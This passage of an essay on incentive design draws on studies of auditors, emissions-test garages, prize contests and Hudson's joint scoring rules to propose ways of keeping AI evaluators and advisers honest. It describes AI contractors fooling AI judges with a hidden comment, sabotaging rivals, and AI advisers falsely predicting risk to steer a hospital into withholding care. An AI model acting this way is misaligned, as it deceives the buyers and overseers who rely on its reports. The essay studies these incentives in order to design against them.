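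Larger profits are unlikely to explain the result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old average price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees. An auditor that had previously measured nothing would therefore typically have earned less by auditing honestly under the new system.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies a market in which evaluators can't compete on price. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, but drivers choose which garage does it. A garage that passes a car may keep a customer for repairs, which are worth far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

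In 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, the garage passed roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues found no such increase at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose.

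They also found the effect almost entirely in cars from model years 1996 to 2000. The test rules for those cars made it easier for a mechanic to pass a car by erasing its stored fault codes first. Local competition therefore seems to have made garages more willing to cheat where cheating was easy.

In Gujarat, competition pushed down the price of audits, but false reports were still common. This weakens one defense of the four-step argument, which is that the garages still made a profit on repairs and would have had little to gain from keeping a customer if competition had pushed repair prices down to cost. In both markets, the party under inspection chose the inspector, so inspectors competed for its business.

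The same could happen with AI evaluators. If contractors could choose the evaluator, companies that sold strict ones would lose customers to companies that sold lenient ones. Under the ERC-8183 standard described earlier, the buyer chooses the evaluator, which creates the opposite danger. A buyer gains 75 by rejecting work that it can use anyway, so a company that wants repeat business has a reason to make its evaluator too harsh.

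A market platform could instead copy the system in Gujarat. It would choose the evaluator at random, pay it a flat fee large enough for a thorough check, and have a different model or a human expert repeat a sample of its evaluations, since a second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes. The platform would also have to charge the same commission on approved and rejected jobs so that it wouldn't gain from lenient verdicts.

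An independent AI judge can still be fooled, but choosing judges at random can also reduce what a contractor expects to gain from fooling one. Suppose the platform picks one of four judges running on different models, and the hidden comment works on only one of them. If the contractor doesn't know which judge it will get, the comment is worth about 1.9 instead of 7.5, a much larger reduction than price competition achieved. The benefit would disappear if the same comment fooled all four.

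### A fixed pool of prizes

Even an evaluator with no money at stake may be too lenient. Managers often rate their staff better than they deserve, and staff who expect this work less. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) looks for the best pay scheme when a reviewer can see how hard each person worked but cares about their welfare to an unknown degree. The buyer can't pay the reviewer for harsh verdicts.

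If the reviewer can decide how many people receive a bonus, a kind reviewer will give it to everybody. The buyer could design the payments to cancel out this bias only if it knew exactly how kind the reviewer was, because a scheme designed for one degree of kindness fails with any other, however small the difference. Letina and colleagues prove that when the buyer doesn't know the reviewer's bias, it can do no better than a contest, in which the buyer fixes a set of prizes in advance and the reviewer decides only who gets which. A kind reviewer can't increase the total and can help one contestant only by hurting another.

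The best set of prizes gives every contestant the same amount except one, who gets nothing. Suppose four contractors each repair a similar module at a cost of 60, and the buyer offers three prizes of 80. If all four do the work properly, the reviewer picks the loser at random, so each contractor receives 60 on average and makes no profit. A contractor that skips the work while the others do theirs comes last and gets nothing.

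The contest solves the problem of the lenient reviewer but doesn't remove the contractors' stakes. Each contractor could lose 80 depending on the reviewer's decision, slightly more than the 75 in the running example. A trick that guaranteed a contractor would not come last would be worth 20 to that contractor, because it would remove a one-in-four chance of losing 80.

Contestants can also gain by harming each other. If one contractor damaged another's code badly enough to ensure that the other came last, the saboteur would be sure of a prize and would again gain 20. Letina and colleagues would give the empty prize to anyone caught doing this, but that works only if the reviewer is likely to notice. They cite a laboratory experiment in which participants sabotaged one another. Contractors might also agree to do less work, although any of them could then secure a prize by doing slightly more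 than the rest.

The contest also gives the reviewer no reason to be accurate. Since the total payment never changes, a reviewer that cares equally about all the contestants loses nothing by handing out the prizes at random. Contractors that expected this would do no work. A reviewer that favours one contestant is also a problem, because it cares who loses. Letina and colleagues suggest hiding the contestants' identities, but this may not be enough if the reviewer is an AI that prefers its own model's style.

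### Scoring advisers against each other

Competition can completely remove one kind of stake if actual outcomes, rather than an evaluator's judgment, determine the score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to do this for advisers who predict the results of a buyer's options.

Hudson gives the example of a hospital that must decide which patients should receive extra care. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital asks an AI system to predict the risk in both cases and rewards it for accuracy. The hospital can test only the prediction for the option it chooses.

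A common way to reward accuracy is to score a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero. If the system predicts honestly, the patient gets extra care and the system scores −0.50 on average. If it falsely predicts a 95% risk of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the system scores −0.33. The system scores higher by steering the hospital towards the worse option, because the outcome is easier to predict when a patient will almost certainly die.

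Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with a single adviser if the buyer always takes the option that looks best and the scoring treats all outcomes alike. Hudson solves it by using two advisers and subtracting each one's score from the other's:

adviser's reward = own score − other adviser's score

If both advisers are honest, each gets a reward of zero whichever option the hospital chooses. A more predictable option would raise both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards it.

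The hospital also has to act on the more favourable prediction for each option. Suppose the first adviser falsely predicts a 95% risk if the patient gets extra care, and the second honestly predicts 20%. The hospital believes the second and provides the care. The first adviser then scores −2.41 on average and the second −0.50, so the first loses 1.91 and the second gains 1.91. If both lied in the same way, the hospital would withhold the care and both would get zero, but either could gain 1.91 by telling the truth.

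The proof assumes at least two advisers who have the same information and care only about their scores. Hudson also shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule works, so a buyer is unlikely to get honest advice by accident. A rival method needs only one adviser, whom the buyer pays in proportion to how good the result is for the buyer, but the buyer has to be able to put a value on that result.

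In experiments with small neural networks, Hudson trained some advisers only for accuracy, and they learned to steer the choice. Their predictions across all the options became less accurate, and the user's benefit stopped rising. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept improving. The same scoring reduced steering in advisers that had already learned it. The test used an artificial world with eight options and eight outcomes, and Hudson hasn't yet extended the theory to advisers with different information.

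The software firm could use this method to choose between patching and rewriting its payment module. Two agents would predict how often the module would fail over the next six months under each option, and the firm would score the predictions afterward. Neither agent should stand to profit from doing the rewrite, since that would give it an outside interest in the firm's choice.

The method is less suited to finished work. A contractor that has delivered its code wants to be paid now, and payment usually depends on an evaluator's opinion. If the firm scored two contractors against each other on that opinion, each would gain by fooling the evaluator, just as in a contest. The firm could wait to see how often each contractor's code failed, but then each contractor would wait six months to recover the 60 it had spent, and some faults would still not have appeared.

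Hudson's method could, however, help with the evaluators. Suppose the firm asks an AI judge how often the new code will fail if installed, and pays the judge for accuracy. If the firm rejects the code, it certainly won't fail in use, so a single judge could earn a perfect score by making good code look dangerous. If the firm scored two judges against each other, neither would gain from a rejection that its own estimate didn't support. The contractor would still have 75 at stake in the judges' predictions.
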